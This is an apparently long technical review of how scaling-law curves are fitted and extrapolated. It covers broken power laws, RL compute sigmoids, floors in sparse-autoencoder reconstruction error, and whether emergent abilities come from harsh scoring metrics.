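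The new form gave the best forecast on 14 of 23 image tasks (61%) and 8 of 9 language tasks (89%). On the original Chinchilla runs, its error in forecasting loss was 0.004, compared with 0.017 for the additive Chinchilla equation. Three of its rivals were simplified versions of it. With enough breaks, all four versions can approximate any smooth positive curve as closely as desired, so greater flexibility does not explain the full version's better forecasts. The versions differ in which shapes they produce easily, and that seems to matter more for extrapolation than the range of shapes an equation can produce in principle.

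### A distribution instead of a single curve

M1 to M4 and the broken forms each give one curve. Lee and colleagues built a method that gives a probability distribution for the value at each larger scale. They generated 1.6 million artificial curves from M3 and M4, some with up to three breaks and some with a rising stretch in the middle, and added noise. They then trained a neural network to assign probabilities to the later values of a curve from its first part. Given real points, the network produces its forecast in one pass, without fitting an equation.

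In effect, this averages over many functional forms, weighting each by how common its shape was among the artificial curves and how well it matches the points. The average error was 0.028 on the image tasks and 0.027 on the 192 language-model curves, both lower than for any of the five fitted equations. The error depends on the mix of artificial curves, though. Adding curves with a rising stretch cut the error on double descent from 0.051 to 0.033, but raised it from 0.015 to 0.019 on a set of mostly simple language curves.

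### How far beyond the fit the test reached

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues split each curve at half its largest scale, so the held-out points reach only twice as far as the fitted ones. Many forecasts made with scaling laws extend much further.

In the worked example, the floored curve and the pure power law differ by only about 0.4% at x = 200, twice the fitted range. That is less than the 1% noise assumed for a single run. A test over that distance mostly measures how well an equation follows the local slope and any bend near the end of the fitted range. It is weak evidence about whether the curve has a floor, or where the floor is.

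Caballero and colleagues report some longer forecasts, including several beyond ten times the fitted range and one beyond 100,000 times. Some of these are selected cases. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, they fitted an equation with six constants to seven model sizes and forecast the result for the largest model. They explain that they show tasks where results varied little between training runs, and that many other tasks would need considerably more than seven points. These successes show that long extrapolations can work, but not how often they do.

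### Breaks that have left no trace

Someone fitting the broken form also has to choose the number of breaks. Caballero and colleagues suggest setting aside the largest few of the fitted points, trying different numbers of breaks on the rest, and keeping the number that best predicts the points set aside. This procedure is fair because it doesn't use the final held-out points. They also suggest dropping small runs that lie before an early, sharp break, and choosing the cutoff in the same way. They describe this as one way to do it, so the analyst still has some freedom.

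The procedure can count only the breaks that already appear in the fitted points. Caballero and colleagues studied this limit by training small models to add four-digit numbers, with training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples and more than 1,000 runs at each size. Performance started to improve much faster at about 415 examples. They could forecast the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, so the successful forecast covered at most the range from 720 to 1,008.

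They then removed the noise by generating points from the fitted equation. They still needed points up to about 415, almost exactly at the break.

This follows from the equation, in which a break at x = d comes from the factor (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(-c₁·f). Suppose the break is sharp, with f = 0.05, and the slope changes by c₁ = 2. At half the scale of the break, (x/d)^(1/f) is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million, and the factor changes y by about one part in ten million, which is too little to detect with any realistic set of training runs. If the break is gradual, with f = 1, the factor already reduces the falling part of the curve by more than half at that scale, so its effect is visible well before the break.

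Caballero and colleagues conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a sufficiently sharp break that lies well beyond the fitted points. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* reaches the same conclusion with several kinds of scale. Its test used a task whose answer depends on four hidden bits out of 40, and on which networks show no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps. Forecasts past a break worked only if some of the fitted points were close to it.

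The Bayesian method does not remove this limit. Lee and colleagues never trained their network on a falling curve with another break still to come, because almost anything could happen after such a break. Allowing for it would make the forecasts very uncertain and less accurate on average. The choice is sensible for improving the average score, but the resulting intervals leave out the possibility of a new break, which is sometimes what the user is worried about.

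### A sigmoid for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts at a task, making successful attempts more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how results improve with this kind of training. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.) They kept 1,000 mathematics problems out of training and, every 100 training steps, measured how often the model solved them. They fitted this pass rate R against compute C with a sigmoid:

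R(C) = R₀ + (K - R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, K is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. This sigmoid is a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute. The alternative was a power law that approaches a ceiling, R = K - D/C^B. When both are written in terms of error instead of pass rate, the sigmoid is M4 with α = 1 and the power law is M4 with α = 0.

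Khatri and colleagues give three reasons for choosing the sigmoid. First, a pass rate has to stay between 0 and 1, and earlier work had found that S-shaped curves forecast such measures better. Second, the power law heads towards minus infinity at low compute, so fitting it means discarding early points, and even their longest run had only about 75 points to fit. The third reason is stability, which they tested by fitting both forms to a run of an 8-billion-parameter model and changing where the fit started.

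| Data used for the fit | Ceiling from power law | Ceiling from sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1.00 | 0.645 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 0.74 | 0.645 |

The pass rate levelled off near 0.65. The power law recovered that ceiling only when fitted to high-compute points alone, such as those from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. This is expected because the sigmoid approaches the power law when C is much larger than C_mid, so the two forms nearly match at high compute but differ at lower compute.

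Both equations have three fitted constants, so simplicity doesn't explain why the sigmoid was more stable. The sigmoid also uses the starting pass rate, which probably helps by fixing its lower end. The fitting procedure may have helped a little too, because it searched for the sigmoid's ceiling only between 0.45 and 0.80. The estimate of 0.645 is well inside that range, but the search could not have returned the power law's estimate of 1.00.

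The sigmoid fitted up to 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the run out to 100,000. For a larger model, a fit up to 16,000 hours closely matched the run out to 45,000, and in many smaller experiments, fits up to 8,000 hours closely matched results out to 16,000. Except for the larger model, whose run went to 2.8 times the fitted compute, these forecasts again cover one doubling. They support using the sigmoid to decide whether to continue a run, but they give weaker support for its ceiling as a long-range prediction.

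In a follow-up a year later, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the sigmoid with a log-linear curve, in which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. They trained the same 14-billion-parameter model in two separate runs, one on mathematics alone and the other on mathematics and coding. Over the first 200 training steps, both curves fitted very well and were often nearly indistinguishable. The team then continued both runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear forecast, while the mixed run levelled off and the sigmoid forecast its average score better.

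Cheng and colleagues also explain why both curves fit so well at first. In their simplified model, training raises the probability that the system picks a valid strategy for a problem. If that probability moves from p to q during the fitted stretch, both curves can match the score with an error that grows only as (q - p)². They calculate that the error stays below 1% for increases of up to 30 percentage points. Under those assumptions, either curve should fit a short stretch almost perfectly, so a close fit gives almost no evidence about which curve will hold beyond it. The log-linear curve must eventually fail because a score cannot exceed 100%, but that limit is not enough to predict when it will fail.

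### Why the true form can forecast worse

A forecast can miss because the equation is wrong (bias) or because noise has pushed the fitted constants away from their true values (variance). The expected squared error against the true curve is the squared bias plus the variance. Another fitted constant can reduce the bias, but it usually increases the variance, especially far from the data. As a rough rule, adding the constant improves the forecast only if its true effect is larger than the standard error of the estimated effect.

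The example with 21 runs from x = 1 to x = 100 is close to that boundary, because the bend caused by the floor is slightly less than one standard error. The floored curve and the pure power law therefore forecast about equally well, although only one of them is the true form. Both typically miss by about 1% at x = 200 and about 5% at x = 10,000. With four times as many runs over the same range, the floored curve's typical error at x = 10,000 would fall below 3%, while the power law's would stay above 5%.

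*Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* fits a saturating form and a plain power law to only the first 100 rounds of its five long toy runs, then forecasts rounds 101 to 500. The power law forecast better in all five, although the saturating form had won by AIC on the same runs. The power law's root mean squared error ranged from 11 to 130 rules, compared with 78 to 504 for the saturating form, in systems that ended with about 900 to 1,200 rules. The saturating form probably did worse because growth slowed too little in the first 100 rounds to show where the curve would level off, and the fits put that point too early.

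The simpler curve is not always the safer forecast. The same study fitted both curves to the first 30 months of new-file counts in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, and forecast the next 30. The saturating form had an error of about 3,300 files, and the power law about 23,900. For code changes to Mathematical Components, another such library, the power law was more accurate, with an error of 471 compared with 31,704 for the saturating form. The study suggests that Mathlib had already passed its fastest growth, whereas Mathematical Components had grown steadily for years and showed no sign of levelling off.

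## Sparse autoencoders: whether reconstruction error has a floor

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a neural network to work out what it is doing. One of their main tools, the sparse autoencoder, also has scaling laws, and researchers again have to choose between a power law and a power law with a floor. The floor in language-model loss mostly reflects the unpredictability of text. For a sparse autoencoder, the floor would be the part of a model's internal state that no autoencoder of the same kind could recover, however large.

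### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, the list has 768 numbers. A common hypothesis is that models represent many more concepts than an activation has numbers, each as a direction in the space of activations, and that only a few concepts are present at a time.

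A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of n directions, called entries, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied a 2013 design by Makhzani and Frey to language models. It works in two steps:

z = TopK(W_enc·(x - b))

x̂ = W_dec·z + b

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the reconstruction and b is a learned offset. The matrix W_enc gives every entry a score, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of k directions plus the offset. Training reduces the squared distance between x and x̂. Nobody specifies the concepts in advance, so researchers work out what an entry represents by reading the texts that activate it. In GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found entries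 for single concepts across several languages and for technical ideas such as algebraic rings.

They report the average squared distance divided by the error of always guessing the average activation, so 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than that guess.

Allowing more active entries can only improve the best available reconstruction, because k directions can only reach points in a flat space of at most k dimensions. But with 768 independent directions active, an autoencoder could rebuild any GPT-2 small activation exactly, whatever the directions meant, so the reconstruction would be no evidence that they match concepts. Even with 512 active entries, many entries were active on a large share of all tokens and were noticeably harder to interpret.

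A larger dictionary can lower the error without raising k, the number of features active on each input. Small dictionaries mostly learn common concepts, so someone looking for a rare one needs to know what a much larger dictionary would recover. If the error keeps falling towards zero, recovering the missing part mainly takes more compute. If it levels off above zero, some of the model's state will stay unexplained unless researchers change the method.

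### The equation with and without a floor

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on activations from a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. The power law without a floor is

L(n, k) = A(k)·n^(-a(k))

and the version with a floor is

L(n, k) = A(k)·n^(-a(k)) + E(k)

Their published constants for the second version, using natural logarithms, are:

- A(k) = exp(-0.50 + 0.26·ln k)
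- a(k) = 0.017 + 0.042·ln k
- E(k) = exp(-1.32 - 0.085·ln k)

With 32 active entries, A is 1.49, the exponent a is 0.163 and the floor E is 0.199. With 128, the exponent rises to 0.221 and the floor drops to 0.177, so a larger dictionary helps more when more entries can be active. At 131,072 entries, increasing the number of active entries from 32 to 128 lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.34. The equation holds only while the number of active entries, k, is small compared with the length of the activation.

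The table below shows the case of 32 active entries. The last column gives the error under a pure power law, which is a straight line on log-log axes through the errors in the first two rows.

| Dictionary entries | Falling part | Floor | Total error | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 17 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 17 billion | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

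At 17 million entries, the floor makes up two thirds of the error. Beyond about 6 billion entries, the straight line predicts an error below the floor, which is impossible under the full equation.

The 0.30 was calculated from the equation, not measured. The team trained an autoencoder of about that size, but lacked the compute to train it to convergence and left it out of this series. Testing the forecast at 17 billion would be much harder. The number of training tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.65 on GPT-4. If that trend continued, a dictionary a thousand times larger would need about 90 times as many tokens and about 90,000 times the compute.

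### A floor or a slower decline

Gao and colleagues initially expected no floor. An autoencoder receives the activation it has to reconstruct, so it does not have to predict anything. With a large enough dictionary, it could have a nearly identical direction for each possible activation and use one at a time. The researchers added a floor to the fitted curve because it substantially improved the fit, and they say they do not fully understand why it is there.

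They hypothesize that activations mix components with different amounts of structure. The least structured component might be random noise, which a dictionary can barely compress. When they trained autoencoders on pure 768-dimensional Gaussian noise with 32 active entries, the error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small activations.

A component that falls this slowly can look like a floor. For example, take the curve

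L = 0.34·(n/131,072)^(-0.04) + 0.079·(n/131,072)^(-0.29)

This equation has no floor, and its slow term has the exponent measured on noise. Between 131,072 and 17 million entries, it stays within about 0.2% of the equation with a floor for 32 active entries. At 17 billion entries it gives about 0.215 instead of 0.23, and at a thousand times that size it gives 0.16 instead of 0.21. Only very precise measurements could distinguish the two equations over the original range. A clear improvement over the straight line is therefore good evidence that the curve bends, but much weaker evidence that it levels off at 0.20.

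### What two dictionary sizes can determine

The GPT-4 equation describes a single layer. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) examines 844 publicly released autoencoders covering all 68 layers of two Google models, Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers). Most layers in each model have autoencoders of only the same two sizes, about 16,000 and 65,000 entries in Gemma 2 2B and about 16,000 and 128,000 in Gemma 2 9B.

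Two sizes are not enough to estimate a floor. At a fixed number of active entries, the floored curve has three constants, so many different curves pass exactly through two points. The errors of 0.42 and 0.30 in the GPT-4 example show how much freedom this leaves:

| Assumed floor | Exponent needed to match both points | Error at 17 billion entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.070 | 0.18 |
| 0.10 | 0.097 | 0.20 |
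| 0.20 | 0.163 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.255 | 0.26 |

Zaher and colleagues therefore fitted a power law without a floor at every layer. They fitted a power law with a floor only at the six layers (three in each model) that had three or more sizes.

If a floor exists, the fit without one understates the exponent, as it did for language-model loss, because part of the total does not shrink. If R(n) is the falling part at n entries, the exponent from a line through two sizes is

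a_line = a - ln[(1 + E/R(n_large)) / (1 + E/R(n_small))] / ln(n_large/n_small)

In the GPT-4 example, the correction is 0.093, which lowers the exponent from 0.163 to 0.070.

Adding a floor changed the exponent even more at the three layers of the smaller Gemma model. With 50 active entries, the exponent was between 0.38 and 0.40 at all three layers when the fit included a floor, but ranged from 0.23 down to 0.12 when it did not. According to the fits with a floor, the error above the floor shrinks at nearly the same rate at all three layers, and the layers differ mainly in their floors. The fits without a floor would suggest instead that larger dictionaries help about half as much at one layer as at another.

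This also complicates a comparison with GPT-4. Zaher and colleagues note that the exponent without a floor is within about 0.03 of GPT-4's 0.181 five sixths of the way through each Gemma model. But the GPT-4 figure comes from the equation with a floor. With a floor, the smaller Gemma model's exponents are about twice as large, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

At five of the six layers, the floored form had a better AIC than three alternatives, including a sum of two power laws like the one above, but AIC does not test extrapolation. The team also removed 19 of the 212 points before fitting. The floored form could not produce these points, some of which showed the curve becoming steeper with size, so removing them makes the levelling off look cleaner.

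The widest dictionaries were probably undertrained as well. Those with about a million entries were trained on 16 billion tokens, compared with 4 billion for those with 16,000 entries. By the convergence rule from GPT-4, the million-entry dictionaries would have needed about 60 billion. Undertraining raises the error at the wide end of the curve, which looks much like a floor. The fitted floors describe these released autoencoders, and fully trained ones might have lower floors.

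### Dimension and curvature

Zaher and colleagues explain the differences between layers by the shape of the set of activations. They treat that set as a manifold, a smooth curve or surface that may have many dimensions. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying on it. A circle, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of one, although it takes two dimensions of space to contain it. Curvature is how quickly the manifold bends away from a flat approximation.

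More dimensions and more curvature should both make a surface harder to reconstruct. A surface with more dimensions needs more dictionary entries to cover it. A curved surface departs from the flat space spanned by the active entries by an amount roughly proportional to curvature times squared distance.

Curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation in the no-floor exponent across layers of the smaller Gemma model and 93% in the larger one. Both curvature and the exponent change smoothly with depth, so a simple function of layer number might predict the exponent equally well. To check, the team held out blocks of neighbouring layers, along with the layer on either side of each block.

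A cubic spline in depth had the best AIC and BIC in both models and an R² of 0.99 on the layers used to fit it. On the held-out blocks, its R² was -1.16 in the smaller model and -0.86 in the larger one, worse than guessing the average. A geometric predictor using only dimension and curvature scored 0.83 and 0.96 on those blocks. Selecting by in-sample scores would therefore have picked the wrong predictor, although the geometric one had an advantage because the team could measure the geometry of the held-out layers directly.

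Dimension and curvature rise and fall together in real models, so the team ran a controlled experiment to separate them. They generated 150 artificial manifolds in a 128-dimensional space, each starting as a flat surface of 4 to 16 dimensions. They left 13 exactly flat and bent the rest by adding random cosine waves, choosing the strength of the bending independently of the dimension. For each manifold, they trained autoencoders with 32 active entries at five sizes, from 256 to 4,096 entries, all under the same stopping rule.

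The main analysis used the 113 curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions. A surface with d dimensions can bend in up to d(d+1)/2 further directions. A six-dimensional surface therefore spans at most 27 directions, which 32 active entries can cover, so curvature need not limit the reconstruction. A seven-dimensional surface can span 35 directions, more than 32 active entries can cover.

| Share of variation explained (R²) | Dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
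|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which error fell with dictionary size | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error remaining at 4,096 entries | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Dimension mostly determined the rate of improvement. Curvature had the larger effect on the remaining error, though dimension also explained almost a quarter of it. The autoencoders reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly, with errors below 0.00002.

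The remaining error is the error of the largest dictionary in the experiment, not a fitted floor. An infinitely large dictionary could match every activation with a single entry. As entries get closer together, the distance from each activation to its nearest entry shrinks, and the error from curvature should shrink too. This conflicts with Zaher and colleagues' argument that curvature leaves some error even in an infinitely large dictionary.

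In practice, that limit may be too far away to matter. On a surface with 20 dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest dictionary entry takes about a million (2^20) times as many entries, and the estimated dimensions at the six Gemma layers run from about 15 to 26. The paper concludes only that the error grows with curvature and falls slowly over the dictionary sizes anyone can train. This is more cautious than its argument about infinite dictionaries, because it leaves open what happens in the infinite limit.

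In both models, ranking the three layers by fitted floor gave the same order as ranking them by dimension or by curvature. Chance alone would produce a matching order in both models one time in 36, so this evidence is suggestive but not strong.

### What larger dictionaries leave behind

Another way to look for a floor is to study the error itself, which is the difference between each activation and its reconstruction. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) fits the linear map that best predicts this error from the activation. The map's prediction is the linear part of the error, and the remainder is the nonlinear part.

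The split is useful because the two parts may have different causes. If the dictionary lacks an entry for a concept, the missing piece lies along a fixed direction in the activation, so a linear map can recover much of it. A larger dictionary could learn that direction. Errors that the autoencoder introduces, such as giving an entry the wrong strength, depend on the activation in a more complicated way.

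Across autoencoders for the same two Gemma 2 models, the linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error. The linear part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew. With the number of active entries held fixed, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers but fell somewhat at some other layers. Larger and smaller dictionaries had high error on mostly the same tokens.

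Engels and colleagues extended both trends for one middle layer, using a horizontal line for the nonlinear part of the error and a power law with a floor for the total. The floor lay above the horizontal line, so if the extrapolation holds, some linear error also remains even in very large dictionaries. This again depends on the assumed functional forms, because a nonlinear part that looks flat over the available sizes could still be falling slowly.

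They tested whether the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ by training new autoencoders on each. The autoencoder trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its entries were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are fairly small, but they are in the direction expected if the nonlinear part contains fewer concepts still to learn.

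With the dictionary unchanged, a better method for choosing the active entries cut the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost the same. A poor choice of entries is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the nonlinear error. Curvature could contribute, since the gap between a curved surface and a flat approximation is not a linear function of position. The two studies are compatible, but neither establishes how much of the fitted floor comes from the activations and how much from this kind of autoencoder.

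### New features or more entries for common ones

A larger dictionary might not find many new concepts, even if the error keeps falling. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models how an autoencoder divides its dictionary entries among features, the concepts present in the activations. Some features are single directions that need one entry each. Others are manifolds, such as circles, and an autoencoder can keep reducing its error by covering them with more entries.

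Their model has two exponents. The i-th most common feature appears with probability proportional to i^(-(1+α)), so a higher α means that features become rare more quickly. With nᵢ entries devoted to it, the error on that feature is proportional to nᵢ^(-β), so a low β means that extra entries keep bringing small improvements for a long time. The best division of N entries minimizes the sum of each feature's frequency times its error, which gives

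nᵢ ∝ i^(-(1+α)/(1+β))

If β is greater than α, this decreases slowly enough that new entries keep reaching rarer features, so the number of features found grows in proportion to N and the total error falls as N^(-α). If β is less than α, the most common features keep a fixed share of the dictionary however large it gets, so the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) and the total error falls as N^(-β).

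If α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for instance, a dictionary with ten times as many entries finds only about five times as many features. In one of the team's simulations, only the most common feature was a manifold, yet a dictionary of 100 million entries found only 3 million features. The error follows a power law in both cases, so a good straight-line fit on log-log axes is not enough to tell which one applies.

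Michaud and colleagues do not settle which case describes real autoencoders. To estimate α, they ranked the entries of two Gemma autoencoders by how often each is active, and measured slopes of -0.57 and -0.74. They read these as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. In their notation, however, the slope is -(1+α), which would make α negative and outside the range the model assumes. A more speculative estimate, based on the scaling exponents of language models, gives an α of 0.07 to 0.34.

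β depends on the shape of the manifold. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, below all of these positive estimates of α, so entries would crowd onto common features. When the distance from the centre also varied, as it would if a concept could be present more or less strongly, the error stopped falling after about two entries per dimension, so crowding would not be a problem. The team considers this second case more realistic and calls it probably the strongest argument against crowding.

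Direct evidence from real models is limited but somewhat reassuring. If many entries covered one manifold, their directions would be nearly identical. Few entries in the Gemma autoencoders had such a close neighbour. In one autoencoder examined more closely, these neighbours did not activate on any of more than 250 million tokens. Close neighbours were more common in an image model, though they may have been simple duplicates.

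Synthetic data such as the spheres can establish that a cause is sufficient to produce an effect, because the experimenter controls everything. The 150 manifolds show that curvature can leave a large error when dimension, training and dictionary size are the same. They do not show that curvature is the main cause of the error in Gemma, where each activation combines many features and may also contain noise.

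Engels and colleagues encountered this limit when they tested their method on artificial activations. They first built the activations from the entries of a real autoencoder and added known amounts of noise. Their estimates of the two kinds of error had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the added noise. When they used sums of random vectors instead, the method failed even without noise. Synthetic results are more convincing when the artificial data share the relevant properties of real activations, but researchers often don't know which properties those are.

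### Low error and useful features

Researchers use reconstruction error as a stand-in for what they want, a set of dictionary entries that correspond to meaningful parts of the model's computation. In the extreme case, an infinite dictionary with one active entry has zero error, but it just lists every activation without explaining the computation.

Gao and colleagues therefore also measured whether the autoencoders recovered 61 known distinctions (such as the sentiment of a review), whether simple text patterns could predict when an entry is active, and whether removing an entry affected only a few output tokens. These measures generally improved with dictionary size, which is evidence that when a larger dictionary lowers the error, the features usually get better too. Allowing more active entries also lowered the error, but it made the text patterns less accurate predictors. The other two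 measures improved until the number of active entries came close to the length of the activation.

Another test replaces the model's activations with their reconstructions and measures how much worse the model predicts text. The largest GPT-4 autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss difference between normal activations and activations set to zero. But setting activations to zero damages a model so badly that even a mediocre reconstruction scores well on this measure. With the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

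Dictionaries with similar reconstruction errors can also have quite different features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trained several kinds of sparse dictionary on the image model DINOv2, repeating the training from different random starting points. Four methods with 32 active entries all explained 95% or 96% of the variation in the activations, but their consistency between runs ranged from 0.67 to 0.90, where higher means more similar dictionaries. A consistent dictionary is not necessarily meaningful, but if the entries change with the random starting point, at least some of them probably reflect the training run more than the model under study.

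## Emergent abilities: new scoring, repeated training and fine-tuning

Loss and reconstruction error matter mainly as guides to what a model can do. Benchmarks measure this more directly, usually as the share of questions a model gets right, but their scores change less regularly than loss. On some tests, models score no better than guessing over a wide range of sizes, and then a somewhat larger model does well. A curve fitted to the flat part does not predict the rise. Instead of changing the curve, researchers have therefore tried scoring the same answers differently, training many copies of one model, or fine-tuning small models on the task.

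### Flat scores followed by a rise

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples from earlier papers and noted the scale at which each appeared.

| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9×10^19 |
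| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3×10^22 |
| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1×10^23 |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1×10^23 |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5×10^24 |

These scales are not fixed properties of the abilities. Wei and colleagues point out that better training data can lower them.

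A flat performance curve can mislead readers about how larger models will do, as results on the Word in Context benchmark show. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance with one worked example in the prompt, and its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be to blame. PaLM later rose well above chance between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, without the major changes they had proposed.

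A plot that stays flat and then rises has at least two possible explanations. The ability may appear abruptly, in which case the right curve has a break, like the broken power laws described earlier. Or the ability may improve steadily while a harsh score hides the improvement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a minimal example of the second case. A hidden quality z grows smoothly with scale s, as z = a·log(s) + b, but the benchmark records only whether z exceeds a pass mark, so the recorded score jumps from 0 to 1 at one scale. Pass-or-fail data from a real break would look identical, so refitting those data cannot distinguish the two explanations.

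### An answer of ten tokens

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, worked out how scoring could produce most of the reported jumps. Suppose an answer has L tokens and earns credit only if every token is right. The probability p of the right token is e^(-loss). If errors on different tokens are independent,

whole-answer accuracy = p^L = e^(-L·loss)

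The table below applies this to a ten-token answer. The last column assumes that loss falls as scale^(-0.5), an exponent chosen only for illustration.

| Per-token accuracy | Per-token loss | Whole-answer accuracy | Average wrong tokens | Relative scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 5.0 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 43 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 4,800 |

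At relative scale 1, the model already gets half the tokens right but almost none of the answers. With an accuracy of 0.001, it has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. Smaller models would usually score zero too. A plot of whole-answer accuracy alone would therefore show a flat line and then a steep rise, even though the loss followed a pure power law throughout.

Errors on different tokens are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, so the formula is only approximate. It still makes testable predictions. A score that counts wrong tokens should improve smoothly, small models should have low but measurable accuracy on a large enough test, and accuracy should shrink by a roughly constant factor with each extra token.

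Schaeffer and colleagues checked all three on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance (roughly the number of tokens that need correcting) instead of accuracy, the jump became a steady improvement. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length about as the formula predicts.

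They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a hand-annotated list of emergent abilities, more than 92% of the cases used one of two metrics: exact string match, which requires the whole answer to be right, or multiple-choice grade, which gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability. BIG-Bench often scores a test in several ways, and the other scores usually showed no jump, so the high share is not just a result of how common those two metrics are. The team also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a sharp enough metric. They knew of no earlier reports of such jumps in those models.

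Rescoring is a good way to tell whether a jump comes from applying a harsh metric to smooth improvement or from a break in the answers themselves. The answers stay the same, so if the jump disappears, the metric was a large part of the cause. Rescoring gives weaker evidence about the exact shape of the underlying curve. The four GPT-3 models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and either a smooth curve or one with a moderate break could pass through the 26-fold gap between the two largest.

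### Replies to the scoring argument

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this argument in 2022. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the right answer improved even in models whose accuracy was near chance. They thought a lack of partial credit could at best partly explain the jumps, because jumps also appear on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

Jason Wei developed the reply in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. One of his objections is that people often care about exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 isn't much use. This is a fair point about which score matters, but it doesn't settle whether a smoother score could forecast exact match. Wei agrees that such a forecast would be very valuable, but says there was no substantial evidence when the post appeared that anyone could make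 one.

The post also notes that on a task that involves transliterating the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss itself has a large kink, so rescoring doesn't remove the jump. Several BIG-Bench scores that give partial credit also rise sharply at the same scale as the exact score. The scoring argument therefore explains many jumps, but probably not all.

### A threshold in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted benchmark scores against training loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens and tested checkpoints, copies saved during training, on 12 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the points from all three sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time scored about as well as a large model with the same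 loss.

On eight benchmarks, the scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K mathematics problems), the scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which they began to rise.

Du and colleagues repeated the test on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous scores. One is the probability the model gives to the right option, which stayed flat until about the same loss. The other is the Brier score, which sums the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. It improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this improvement did not come from answering questions better.

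The argument compares two models whose answers don't depend on the questions. On a four-option test where each option is right equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. Moving from the first to the second halves the error without linking any question to its answer. Only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing, and the language models tested reached that only after their loss had fallen below the threshold.

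This matters for one of the 2023 tests, in which LaMDA's jumps on four BIG-Bench tasks disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues think the plotted scores had been divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on those tasks, and the smooth curve mostly shows smaller models becoming less confident in their wrong answers.

The loss threshold also connects emergence to the dispute about floors. If loss follows E + (N₀/N)^a, where N is the number of parameters, it reaches a threshold η at

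N = N₀·(η - E)^(-1/a)

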